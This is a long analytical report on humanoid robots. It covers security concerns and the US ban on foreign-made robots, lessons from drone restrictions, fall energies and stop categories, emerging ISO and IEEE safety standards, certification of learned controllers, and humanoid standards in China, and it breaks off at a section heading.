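Humanoids would be a poor tool for watching large numbers of people. Only about 50,000 shipped worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026, while the Shark researcher saw about 30 times that number of vacuums in one day. Many of the humanoids are also in classrooms or on stages. A foreign intelligence service would have more use for a humanoid at one chosen site, such as a police station or a chip factory.

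Unlike a hacked camera, a hacked humanoid can move. An intruder who switched off a 41 kg robot's collision detection could injure someone using only the robot's normal movements. How likely that is depends on the design. If the safety functions run on the same computer as the network connection, one break-in can compromise both, but a separate emergency stop could still cut the power.

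## Do bans based on where a robot is made reduce the risk?

The American ban will probably reduce the risk that the Chinese government uses a robot maker to spy on or disrupt American workplaces. It does much less to address accidental security flaws, which explain most of the publicly known cases, and it leaves today's Chinese models on sale.

### The case for a ban

A security test can find flaws, but it can't prove that a robot has no hidden means of access. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), the chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics told Congress that tampering by a manufacturer can be "practically impossible to rule out".

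Hardware is the hardest part to check. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, points out in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* that a software backdoor exists in every copy, so a researcher who finds it once has found it everywhere. But a spy could alter a chip in a single robot, on the production line or during shipping, and testers who examined other robots would find nothing. Banning robots from Chinese factories removes the opportunity to tamper with them on those production lines, but not the risk of tampering during shipping, since someone could intercept a shipment from any country.

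A maker can also change a robot's software after the test, and the Chinese state can pressure a company to do so. With a ban, the government doesn't have to check every update for as long as the robot is in use.

Supporters also argue for acting early. Michael Robbins, who heads AUVSI, a trade association for drone and robot companies, argues in *Testimony of Michael Robbins* (2026) that restricting a foreign product costs more as more people come to depend on it. He thinks China is repeating its drone strategy, which was to subsidise production and purchases at home, export cheaply, and then benefit when foreign customers found it hard to switch.

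American universities have already partly switched to Chinese robots. According to Fiorillo, Boston Dynamics' Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022, before cheaper Chinese robots took over. Students who learn on a Unitree robot may later write software for it or recommend it to an employer.

Both witnesses represent companies that would gain from weaker competition. DroneXL (2026) points out that AUVSI's talk of "foreign-subsidized competition" comes from its earlier campaign against the Chinese drone maker DJI. Robbins's claim that Chinese firms sell below cost doesn't fit Unitree well. The average price of its humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, but the company still had a gross margin of 51% in the third quarter of 2026. Subsidies may have lowered its costs, but it isn't selling robots for less than they cost to make.

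### The case against

A robot built in America can have the same flaws as one built in China. In IMPO's article, Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, says "Security is a property of engineering, not geography." He supports the government's aims but wants it to test the devices too. Ghost Robotics' robot dog illustrates his point, because it has serious flaws with no confirmed fix. The company's chief executive, Gavin Kenneally, backs the ban and calls spyware on Chinese robots "an active fact" in Koetsier's *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (2026).

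The ban also leaves the best-known vulnerable robots on the market. Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and its Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs all had FCC authorisation before the cut-off (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Dealers can therefore keep selling the G1, which has a radio flaw that no update can fix, but a repaired successor would need approval from the Department of War.

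Allied companies face the same rule as Chinese ones, though in practice they may escape it more easily. Krell counted 15 non-Chinese drone suppliers, and no Chinese ones, that won approval within months of the drone ban. Even Robbins wants Congress to protect allies by law rather than leave them to officials' discretion. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of the American company FORT Robotics, also thinks the ban is too broad.

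Laboratories may lose access to cheap robots before replacements are available. In Demaitre's *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (2026), the robotics adviser Georg Stieler warns that this could slow American research in the near term. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis thinks cheap Chinese humanoids have also helped American robot makers, because their stage shows and promotions introduce customers to the technology. The exemption for research imports should reduce the effect on laboratories.

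The ban's own backers give some support to the charge of protectionism. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the ban primarily a security measure but says it creates "a protected commercial market". Robert Little, an industry adviser, told Manufacturing Dive that bringing production to the United States was the rule's "ultimate purpose". Semafor reports that American makers had lobbied for action for months. The approval process also suggests a protectionist aim because it requires an American production plan, though a protectionist rule can still improve security.

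Beijing makes the same charge. Chan's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that protectionism would "only hurt the interests of U.S. companies and consumers". China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory despite its neutral wording and threatened countermeasures. China later introduced export controls on legged-robot technology, but officials did not present them as retaliation.

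American robot makers mostly favour the ban, with reservations. Evan Beard of Standard Bots, which makes industrial robots, strongly supports it. Brad Porter of Cobot calls it a "sensible first step" but warns that "protection and leadership are different things".

### What happened with drones

The United States restricted DJI in stages. Congress first limited what federal agencies could buy, then ordered a security review with a one-year deadline. The FCC added foreign drones to the Covered List in December 2025.

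The early restrictions did little to reduce DJI's dominance among users. Robbins cites federally funded research that detected drones by the identification signals they broadcast in flight. DJI had made 96% of the drones detected through late 2025. That figure measures which drones people fly, so it isn't directly comparable with DJI's share of US commercial drone sales, which Robbins puts at close to 80%. In a 2021 survey, more than 90% of the public safety agencies that used drones flew DJI models.

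The effect of bans on domestic production is harder to judge. Stieler points out that the United States still has no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Americans could still freely buy DJI drones then, so Skydio's exit is evidence that limits on government purchases didn't create a consumer industry. It doesn't show what a full ban would do.

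Robbins says American drone makers are now expanding and their costs are falling, but gives no prices or production figures. He concedes that buyers may pay more for "trusted" products at first. Without figures from before and after December 2025, we can't tell from the drone case whether a full ban raises prices or output.

New tariffs will make the ban's effect harder to isolate. In August 2026, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on drones that weigh more than 25 kg at take-off or carry thermal cameras, and 25% on most others. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts* explains that drones from the EU, Japan, South Korea and some other partners pay 15% if almost all their hardware and software comes from those places or the United States. The duty on a $5,000 Chinese drone with a thermal camera would therefore be $5,000, compared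 with $750 for a qualifying Japanese drone at the same price. The government evidently did not think the ban was enough alone, and the Section 232 talks on robots could also lead to a combination of bans and tariffs.

The drone restrictions also suggest two ways the robot ban could change. Companies responded to the drone restrictions by selling barely disguised DJI technology, according to Slashdot's *Who Wins and Who Loses After US Bans Foreign Robots?*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. Existing robot models may also lose their protection. The law firm Pillsbury describes an FCC proposal to stop imports and marketing of some "military-grade" foreign drones that the agency had already authorised.

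The comparison with drones is strongest on timing. DJI had a decade to build its American customer base, whereas Unitree's main US distributor has sold only about 1,500 humanoids and robot dogs. Few Americans would have to replace a robot they rely on, so Robbins is probably right that restrictions would cost less now than later.

The drone restrictions are a weaker guide to what American industry will gain from the robot ban. Drones already had paying users when the government restricted them, so a rival could win orders by replacing DJI. Most humanoids in the United States are for research or entertainment, and blocking Chinese models doesn't create factory jobs that a humanoid can do. But American robot makers should find it easier than drone makers to keep producing, because the robot ban doesn't cover parts.

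### Three ways to write the rule

A ban based on where a robot is made can fail to cover robots that a foreign company controls. As Sidley explains, the test for whether a robot is domestic does not consider where it was designed or where its software was written. A Chinese company could in principle build a humanoid in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and keep sending it updates from Hangzhou. This ban would not cover that robot, though other rules might stop the arrangement.

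A ban can be based on a product's links to named countries. The US rule on connected vehicles, for example, covers software and hardware with links to China or Russia, wherever the car is assembled. The rule leaves most products from allied countries unaffected, and Robbins praises its system of authorisations, which lets regulators permit some transactions under conditions. But a company can hide its ownership or sell through another brand, and Chinese robots have already appeared in the United States under other names.

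The vehicle rule also phases in over several model years, giving companies time to adapt. A similar delay for robots would have helped companies such as Intel plan replacements, but Chinese makers could have kept launching new models in the meantime. The GUARD Act on market access would set a shorter timeline. According to the House Select Committee on China, agencies would review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries, and any product they hadn't reviewed within a year would go on the Covered List automatically. A harmless robot could therefore be banned because officials missed the deadline.

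The third approach is to test every robot, whoever makes it, and limit what the maker can do afterwards. Data would stay on servers in the customer's country. An independent company or the customer would check each update and sign it with a digital key, and the robot would refuse software without that signature. Testers could have found many of the flaws researchers reported in Chinese and American robots. But a dishonest maker could build in a second way to install software that bypasses the signature check, and checking updates would delay urgent security patches.

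| Problem | Ban by place of production | Ban by link to named countries | Testing, local data and controlled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access in a new Chinese-built robot | Blocked, unless the robot wins approval | Blocked once the rule applies | Found only sometimes |
| Chinese-controlled software in a US-built robot | Not stopped if the robot passes the domestic test | Blocked | Limited by outside control of updates |
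| Accidental flaw in an American robot | Not stopped | Not stopped | Often found |
| Flawed robots already in use | Not removed | Not removed, unless the rule covers them | Could be tested and repaired |
| Secure robot from an ally | Blocked without approval | Allowed | Allowed |

A country-based ban best addresses the risk of a Chinese company acting under orders from Beijing, while testing is better suited to the flaws that researchers have demonstrated. Governments could combine the two by requiring tests for every robot and applying a country-based ban at police stations, chip factories and other sensitive sites. Robbins opposes exemptions based on where a robot works, because owners can easily move or resell it. The objection is fair for small robots, but a buyer at a sensitive site could still check a robot's origin before letting it in.

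A ban based on where a robot is made is the weakest of the three as a security measure. Its main advantage is that it also encourages companies to build factories in America.

### What has changed since July 2026

Unitree has lost little so far. The American share of its revenue had already fallen from 19.5% to 13.3% by the latest period covered in its prospectus. On annual revenue of about $250 million, 13.3% is roughly $33 million. Total revenue still grew 70% in the third quarter, although that could hide a fall in American sales.

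American buyers can still get current Unitree models. In the Open Robotics forum discussion *Chinese legged/humanoids banned in USA, what are the alternatives?*, someone who runs a website listing humanoids for sale in the United States reports that the FCC had listed twelve robot product lines with Conditional Approval by 30 October, up from the first few lawn mowers and warehouse robots.

The only humanoid among the twelve is Lightberry's Lumi, which is built on a Unitree G1. Its approval is surprising because lawyers expected officials to reject robots that relied heavily on Chinese suppliers. If the department approved Lumi because Lightberry controls its software, it has accepted part of the argument for judging a robot by who can update it.

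RoboStore, Unitree's American distributor, has worked with more than 150 universities, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Two weeks after the ban, it launched Robo Inc., which plans to assemble robots in a 66,000-square-foot factory on Long Island by early 2027. The ban can't have been the original reason for the new company, which had already operated in secret for a year, according to The Robot Report's *RoboStore launches Robo Inc. to help U.S. organizations deploy robots* (2026). Robo Inc. plans to use global supply chains, but its robots will need enough American parts to pass the domestic test.

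Robot companies are split over the ban. The Boston non-profit MassRobotics surveyed 14 in August. Six expected the ban to help them, six expected it to hurt and two expected no effect, based on percentages in Demaitre's *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (2026). Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to favour the ban, while those with foreign supply chains tended to oppose it. Four planned to move production to the United States but had not started. The survey is too small to represent the industry, and it measured expectations rather than sales.

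The larger numbers in news coverage are forecasts. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) projects that in a worst case, where the ban lasts until 2030, US humanoid volumes would be 41% below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 58% below in 2030. IDC expects Chinese makers to redirect some sales to Europe. Koetsier links those percentages to more than $6 billion in lost revenue, but IDC's $6 billion figure also includes robot vacuums and commercial robots.

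IDC partly blames American makers' dependence on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets. That dependence matters mainly for the domestic test, since companies can still import parts. IDC's more convincing reason is that it doesn't expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, which would leave at least two years with few new low-priced models.

Koetsier also cites OpenMind research suggesting that robot prices could triple, from $50,000 to $150,000. The content rule alone is unlikely to triple prices. Suppose a robot contains $40,000 of parts, all foreign, and American equivalents cost twice as much. Replacing enough parts to reach the 65% threshold would raise the total cost of parts to about $59,000, an increase of 48%. A laboratory that would have bought Unitree's next cheap robot could still face a much larger increase, because it might have to buy an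 American robot built for factory work instead.

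## What makes a walking robot dangerous, and what do international safety standards require?

A walking robot needs working motors, sensors and balance software to stay upright, so it falls over when its power is cut and can land on someone. Machine-safety rules, however, assume that a machine is safest when it is off. This is true of a factory arm, because brakes lock its joints and bolts hold its base to the floor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between this assumption and walking robots the "fail-passive gap".

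A walking robot can still fall if its joints lock in mid-stride. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) advises engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. The report comes from a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards.

### How hard can a falling robot hit someone?

A standing robot stores energy equal to its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor stores about 240 joules, and a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m stores about 620 joules. The larger robot is close to the average humanoid, which Prather and Keller put at 163 cm and 66 kg.

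The average force of an impact is the energy divided by the distance over which the robot comes to rest. The table uses a distance of 5 cm, on the assumption that the person's body and the robot's covering compress slightly.

| | 35 kg robot | 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in a complete fall | 240 joules | 620 joules |
| Average force over 5 cm | 4,800 newtons | 12,400 newtons |
| Energy released by a 30-degree lean | 32 joules | 83 joules |
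| Average force over 5 cm | 640 newtons | 1,700 newtons |

The worst case is a complete fall onto a small child or someone lying down. The robot would hit a standing adult earlier in its fall, so the table includes a 30-degree lean.

These estimates assume a rigid robot that falls from a standstill, doesn't try to catch itself and transfers all its energy to the person. In a real fall, the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the energy, and a standing adult would stumble backwards, which would lower the force. But the peak force is higher than the average, and a robot that is walking or carrying a box has more energy.

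Collaborative robot arms work beside people without a fence. A 2016 specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains that employers must either prevent collisions or keep them below those limits. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze and 280 for a brief impact. A complete fall by the smaller robot would exert about 17 times the brief-impact limit, and even the 30-degree lean would exert more than twice that limit. The person and the padding would have to give way by 86 cm to keep the average force of the complete fall down to 280 newtons.

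The limits mark roughly where contact starts to cause pain, and serious injury takes much more force, so we can't use the comparison to judge how badly the person would be hurt. The limits also come from work on single robot arms, and Prather and Keller consider the right limits for humanoids "completely unknown".

Speed limits make a walking robot's collisions gentler and stopping easier, but they do little to reduce the energy of a fall. China's new national standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A 70 kg robot moving at that speed has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, one-seventieth of what it would release by falling over.

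### Why the usual stop commands don't fit

The standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Fixed arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes hold it in place | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine stops, then goes off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold it | Stops walking, then falls unless it has sat down or has support |
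| 2 | Stays on after the machine stops | Holds its position under power | Stands, as long as its balance system works |

A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, comes closest to what a walking robot needs, but machine-safety rules don't allow it as an emergency stop because an emergency stop must end with the power off. It also relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed.

A walking robot can fall if it stops too abruptly. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but when one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step and put that foot where it helps the robot balance before it can stand still. Engineers therefore have to plan for the longest stopping time in the walking cycle.

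Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested the limits of existing safety equipment with a Unitree G1 EDU, which carried small cubes between two workstations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. Anyone stepping through the open side would interrupt a light curtain, and a safety controller would send the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. Every component in this chain up to the robot was certified. But the G1's onboard computer isn't built for safety functions, and nobody has established how often its balance software fails.

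The researchers cut the wireless link in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell on one stop in five would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve trials. The researchers left measurements of stopping distance at different speeds for a later study.

The stopping time also determines how far away people must stay. Under ISO 13855, the minimum distance is the total stopping time multiplied by a human walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, plus an allowance for the type of sensor. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.76 metres before the allowance. That is longer than the short side of the robot's work area. With the paper's upper limit for the wireless delay, 192 milliseconds, the stopping time rises to nearly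 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. A robot walking towards the person would need more distance.

### How reliable does a safety function have to be?

Engineers grade a safety function, such as stopping when someone enters a work area, by how often it fails dangerously. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e less than one per ten million. Other standards use a parallel scale of safety integrity levels, or SILs.

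According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets default targets for robot workplaces of level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop. Designers can choose a different target if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

To show that a system meets its target, engineers combine the failure rates of its components with the amount of backup, the share of faults the system detects and the chance that one cause disables both the main part and its backup. Siemens' reference design for an ordinary emergency stop has a total rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, well within level e. In that design, a pair of heavy-duty switches cuts the power at the final step. The humanoid cell uses balance software instead, for which there is no failure rate to include in the calculation.

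A manufacturer could try to measure the rate of dangerous failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours, it would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night could reach that in a little over four months. Strictly speaking, an update to the balance software would restart the count.

Prather and Keller have a more basic objection to using failures per hour. The measure works well for parts that wear out or break at random, but a fall often depends on what the robot was doing and where. A humanoid can slip on a wet floor even when every component is working, and three million hours on dry concrete would reveal little about that risk.

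### What the existing standards cover

ISO 12100 gives the general method for assessing the risk of any machine, including humanoids. Designers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by warning users. The risk of a humanoid is difficult to estimate because there is no standard test of how likely it is to fall. Each maker has to produce its own evidence, so customers cannot easily compare robots.

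ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with Part 1 for the robot itself and Part 2 for the complete installation. Standard Bots' *Collaborative robot safety standards you must know* explains that the 2025 revision absorbed the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 and replaced the term "cobot" with "collaborative applications" because safety depends on how people use a robot. An arm that is harmless when it moves a sponge may be dangerous when it moves a knife. The standard does not apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO (2025).

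It is less clear whether ISO 10218 covers a humanoid in a factory. Akshay Chalana, commenting on an article in The Robot Report, argued that the old edition excluded robots on mobile platforms, while the new one excludes only their mobility. On that reading, the standard covers a humanoid's arms but not its legs, which would be hard to assess separately because the robot swings its arms to keep its balance. The two main methods of protecting people, keeping the robot at a distance and limiting its force, also depend on the robot staying where it is when its joints stop.

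ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those used in homes. The 2014 edition requires makers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning or falling, but for test methods it refers them to wheelchair standards. A wheelchair tips if its weight moves too far to one side, and the tests don't measure whether a humanoid can regain its balance by taking a step or will fall by taking the wrong one.

The new edition of ISO 13482 adds guidance on functional safety and on physical contact with people. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a final draft ready for formal approval, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so by December the new edition was probably close to publication or already published.

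Prather and Keller found only one robot safety standard that doesn't exclude balancing robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, and it covers only the risk that a heavy or badly placed load tips the robot over.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It will cover robots with two legs, four legs or self-balancing wheels. A humanoid on a stable wheeled base doesn't need active control to stay upright, so it would fall outside the standard. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) mentions a companion document, ISO 26058-1, apparently for statically stable robots of that kind.

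Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is writing the standard. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* describes a meeting of 40 to 50 experts in Barcelona. The standard was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, when the committee's members comment on the text. Le Fil Robotique reported in September that it still had no publication date.

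As of December 2026, the draft's latest confirmed stage is 30.20. It still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Novanta makes robot components and takes part in the working group, so it should know the schedule, but standards often run late.

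| Project | What it covers | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-2 | Installing those robots in a workplace | Planned |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft, September 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

ISO 25785-1 will not cover many of the humanoids now in use. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't cover robots on stages, in shops or in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which could include many robots that collect training data, if people steer them throughout. Factories and warehouses, where the standard most clearly applies, still receive less than a fifth of humanoid shipments.

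Proposals also differ on how specific the requirements should be. Novanta wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, since control systems are changing quickly. Prather and Keller complain that many current robot standards are already too vague, with phrases such as "fit for the safety goal", and want numerical targets. A standard could satisfy both by defining the outcome as a number, such as a maximum rate of falls under a given push, without specifying the type of balance controller. Choosing the number is hard because there is no agreed way to measure stability yet.

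### What the IEEE study group recommended

The IEEE group spent 18 months on the question and published its report in September 2025. Its mission was to establish a framework for developing humanoid standards (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*), so it did not write a standard itself. It identified the standards needed for classifying humanoids, measuring their stability, and guiding how they behave around people.

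Stability was the most urgent issue. The report proposes that testers push a standing robot to measure the largest force it can withstand, count its stumbles on slopes and uneven ground, and repeat these tests while it carries a load or hands something to a person. Testers would also make the robot fall and measure the impact and how well it recovers. A robot that can control the direction of its fall could at least fall away from people.

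The report also suggests that ASTM International, an American standards body, should lead on test methods, IEEE on ways to measure performance and ISO on safety thresholds. Prather and Keller admit that nobody has shown that a robot which does well on such tests will do well at work. There are more combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance than anyone could test.

HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* describes a working group that is developing common terms and technical specifications for gaze, gestures, touch and personal distance. These specifications are useful because a worker who can see that a robot is about to turn can step out of the way. The group also worries that a lifelike robot encourages people to trust it too much. Its survey of experts and members of the public received 50 responses, enough to collect ideas but not to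 set limits.

Work on testing standards has moved faster than work on safety standards. China.com.cn's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) announced the first international standard for legged robots on 1 September 2026. The standard apparently tests how they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). It is probably ISO 18646-5, a performance standard that was nearly complete when the IEEE group reported. Three weeks after the announcement, Le Fil Robotique still listed a text on legged locomotion as unfinished, perhaps because it was summarising an older guide. A performance standard can be used to compare how well robots climb stairs, but it doesn't set a level at which a robot is safe to work beside.

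### How can engineers certify a learned control model?

Conventional safety software is short and simple enough that engineers can read every line and test it in each situation they have listed. They have no such list for a learned control model. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on its examples, and engineers can't tell from the numbers what it will do in a setting the examples didn't cover. For instance, it might misjudge a loose rug if it was trained on hard floors, or fail to recognise a person crouching behind a box.

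No part has broken in either example, so an analysis of component failures would miss the problem. Carmakers met the same problem with automated driving and now use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Prather and Keller want a similar analysis for humanoids.

Carmakers also had much more data to work with. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports an estimate by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that humanoid makers are about a decade behind the self-driving industry in building systems that learn from every failure. Cass's company has an interest in selling such services, but he is right that safety depends mostly on how robots perform in rare and messy conditions, which polished demonstration videos don't show. Koetsier expects humanoids to start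 working outside safety cages within 18 months, before ISO 25785-1 is due.

The most common proposal is to let the learned model control the task and add a separate, certified safety controller that can override it. The safety controller only has to check simple limits, such as how fast an arm is moving or how close a person is, and intervene when one is breached, so it needs no information about how the model works. This works well for a fixed arm, because the controller can always cut the power as a last resort.

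To stop a humanoid, the safety controller has to hand the robot back to the balance software. If that software is also a learned model, the certified controller depends on an uncertified component. Because of this dependence, the equipment in Ding and colleagues' experiment could reliably send a stop command but could not guarantee that the robot would stay upright. The researchers also left the G1's own obstacle detection out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

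One way around this is to give the safety controller its own simple balance program, which engineers could analyse fully. The program would need a safety-rated computer and trustworthy sensors, and it would have to be able to take over at any point in a step. It won't be able to restore the robot's balance from some positions.

Several of the Siemens researchers helped develop a monitor designed to avoid those positions. It predicts whether the robot could still stop safely from its current state, and triggers a stop before that becomes impossible. But the monitor is itself a learned model, so it gives a probability rather than a guarantee. It could reduce the number of falls, but it can't provide the failure rate that certification requires.

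A robot with perfect balance could keep within its speed limit and still put a pan of boiling water where a toddler can reach it. Simple limits on speed and force can't detect that kind of error, because the danger depends on the task and the people involved. This matters much more in homes than in a warehouse where the robot moves the same plastic boxes all day.

Prather and Keller suggest physical measures that don't depend on software, including soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead supports in hazardous areas. Most current humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic, and the only exceptions the group found were 1X and Clone. The group also describes a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. Whenever someone entered the zone, the robot would stand almost motionless. For a robot of average height, the zone would be more than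 3 metres across, so in a busy aisle the robot would spend much of its time standing still.

For now, the most convincing protections are keeping people physically separated from the robots and using stable bases, because engineers can assess both with existing methods. But both measures reduce the advantage of a human shape.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and surviving falls, rather than with these certification problems. Fewer looked at standards, and those that did were slow to take up the key ones.

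### Injuries and near misses

Reports of the best-known incidents come from videos and court papers, which are poor sources for judging risk. In February 2025, a widely shared video from a festival in Tianjin appeared to show a Unitree H1 lurching towards spectators at a barrier before staff pulled it back. A short clip can't show whether the robot tripped, its software failed or an operator made a mistake.

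In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The skull allegation is about the robots' strength, not an actual injury, but the energy estimates above make it plausible for a heavy robot.

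Neither case helps to calculate an injury rate, which requires a count of injuries and of the hours people spend within reach of a humanoid. Shipment figures include neither. Most humanoids so far have gone to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, where probably few people work beside one for a full shift. A low number of injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the robots are safe enough for a crowded factory or a home.

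## What rules must a humanoid meet in China, the European Union and the United States?

No government in these three markets tests a humanoid's safety before it goes on sale. In the European Union, the manufacturer normally assesses the robot itself and takes legal responsibility for the result. China is writing standards specifically for humanoids, but most are voluntary or unfinished. The United States leaves safety mainly to employers, private testing companies and the courts.

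This section compares how the three sets of rules apply to a hypothetical two-legged, 70 kg humanoid that moves boxes in warehouses. It has cameras, microphones, Wi-Fi and a voice assistant. A learned model controls its movements, and its maker updates its software over the internet.

### China's plan for humanoid standards

On 28 February 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry (MIIT) released the humanoid robots and embodied intelligence standardization (HEIS) system. It sets out the standards China intends to write, so a company can't test its robot against it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that more than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped prepare the system.

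| Part of the system | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Foundational and common standards | Matters that affect every humanoid, such as terminology |
| Brain-inspired intelligence and computing | AI models, training data and computing |
| Limbs and components | Parts such as arms, legs and hands |
| Complete machines and systems | The finished robot and how its parts work together |
| Applications | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings |
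| Safety and ethics | Safeguards from design to disposal |

Chinese engineers often divide a robot's software into a "brain", which interprets instructions and plans tasks, and a "cerebellum", which controls movement. The second part of the standard system covers both, including how companies train and deploy the models, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). MIIT's founding plan for the committee proposed only five parts and had no separate section for AI.

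The plan invites experts from companies, universities and research institutes to join the committee, MIIT/TC08, and has the Chinese Institute of Electronics run its secretariat. The committee's task is to work on industry standards, which a ministry issues for its own sector. A separate regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approves national standards.

The committee also published a first list of 52 standards in February, but these were priorities for the industry, not a count of standards ready to use. SESEC separately lists 14 projects on embodied AI and humanoids, none of them published at the time. Six were being drafted, three were out for public comment, two were awaiting approval, two were at the research stage and one, on grading robots' intelligence, was listed as cancelled. But a document on the same subject had reached the approval stage by October, according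 to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), so officials may have restarted the project.

In August 2026, MIIT proposed completing at least 100 key standards by 2028 and getting more than 200 companies to promote and apply them (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). The draft covers the same six areas as the HEIS system. It would standardise how testers grade a humanoid's abilities, which could help a warehouse owner compare two robots. Public comment closed on 23 September.

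### Which Chinese standards are binding?

China has three grades of national standard. Mandatory standards are marked GB, and companies can't legally make, import or sell a product that fails one. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them or the company publicly claims to follow them. The lowest grade is the guiding technical document, marked GB/Z. Nine of the 14 projects on SESEC's list have a Z in their project numbers, so they won't bind the maker of the warehouse robot even when finished.

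China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, covering general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task operation. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing robots. The standards mostly deal with functions and performance, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, though they also include a recommended speed limit near people. The five technical standards belong to a GB/T series, which is voluntary, so a maker can sell a robot that doesn't meet them.

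Robot makers helped write these standards. Gasgoo reports that Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi worked on the perception standard. Their experience makes the requirements more practical, but helping to write them also lets the companies favour tests their own robots can pass.

Two other drafts, which had both gone out for public comment by October, cover datasets of whole-body movement and general requirements for teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from a distance. In June, MIIT also proposed industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories, for after-sales service, and for connections between systems. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026) reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation. Legs therefore have a clearer use there than in most warehouses.

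### The first mandatory rules

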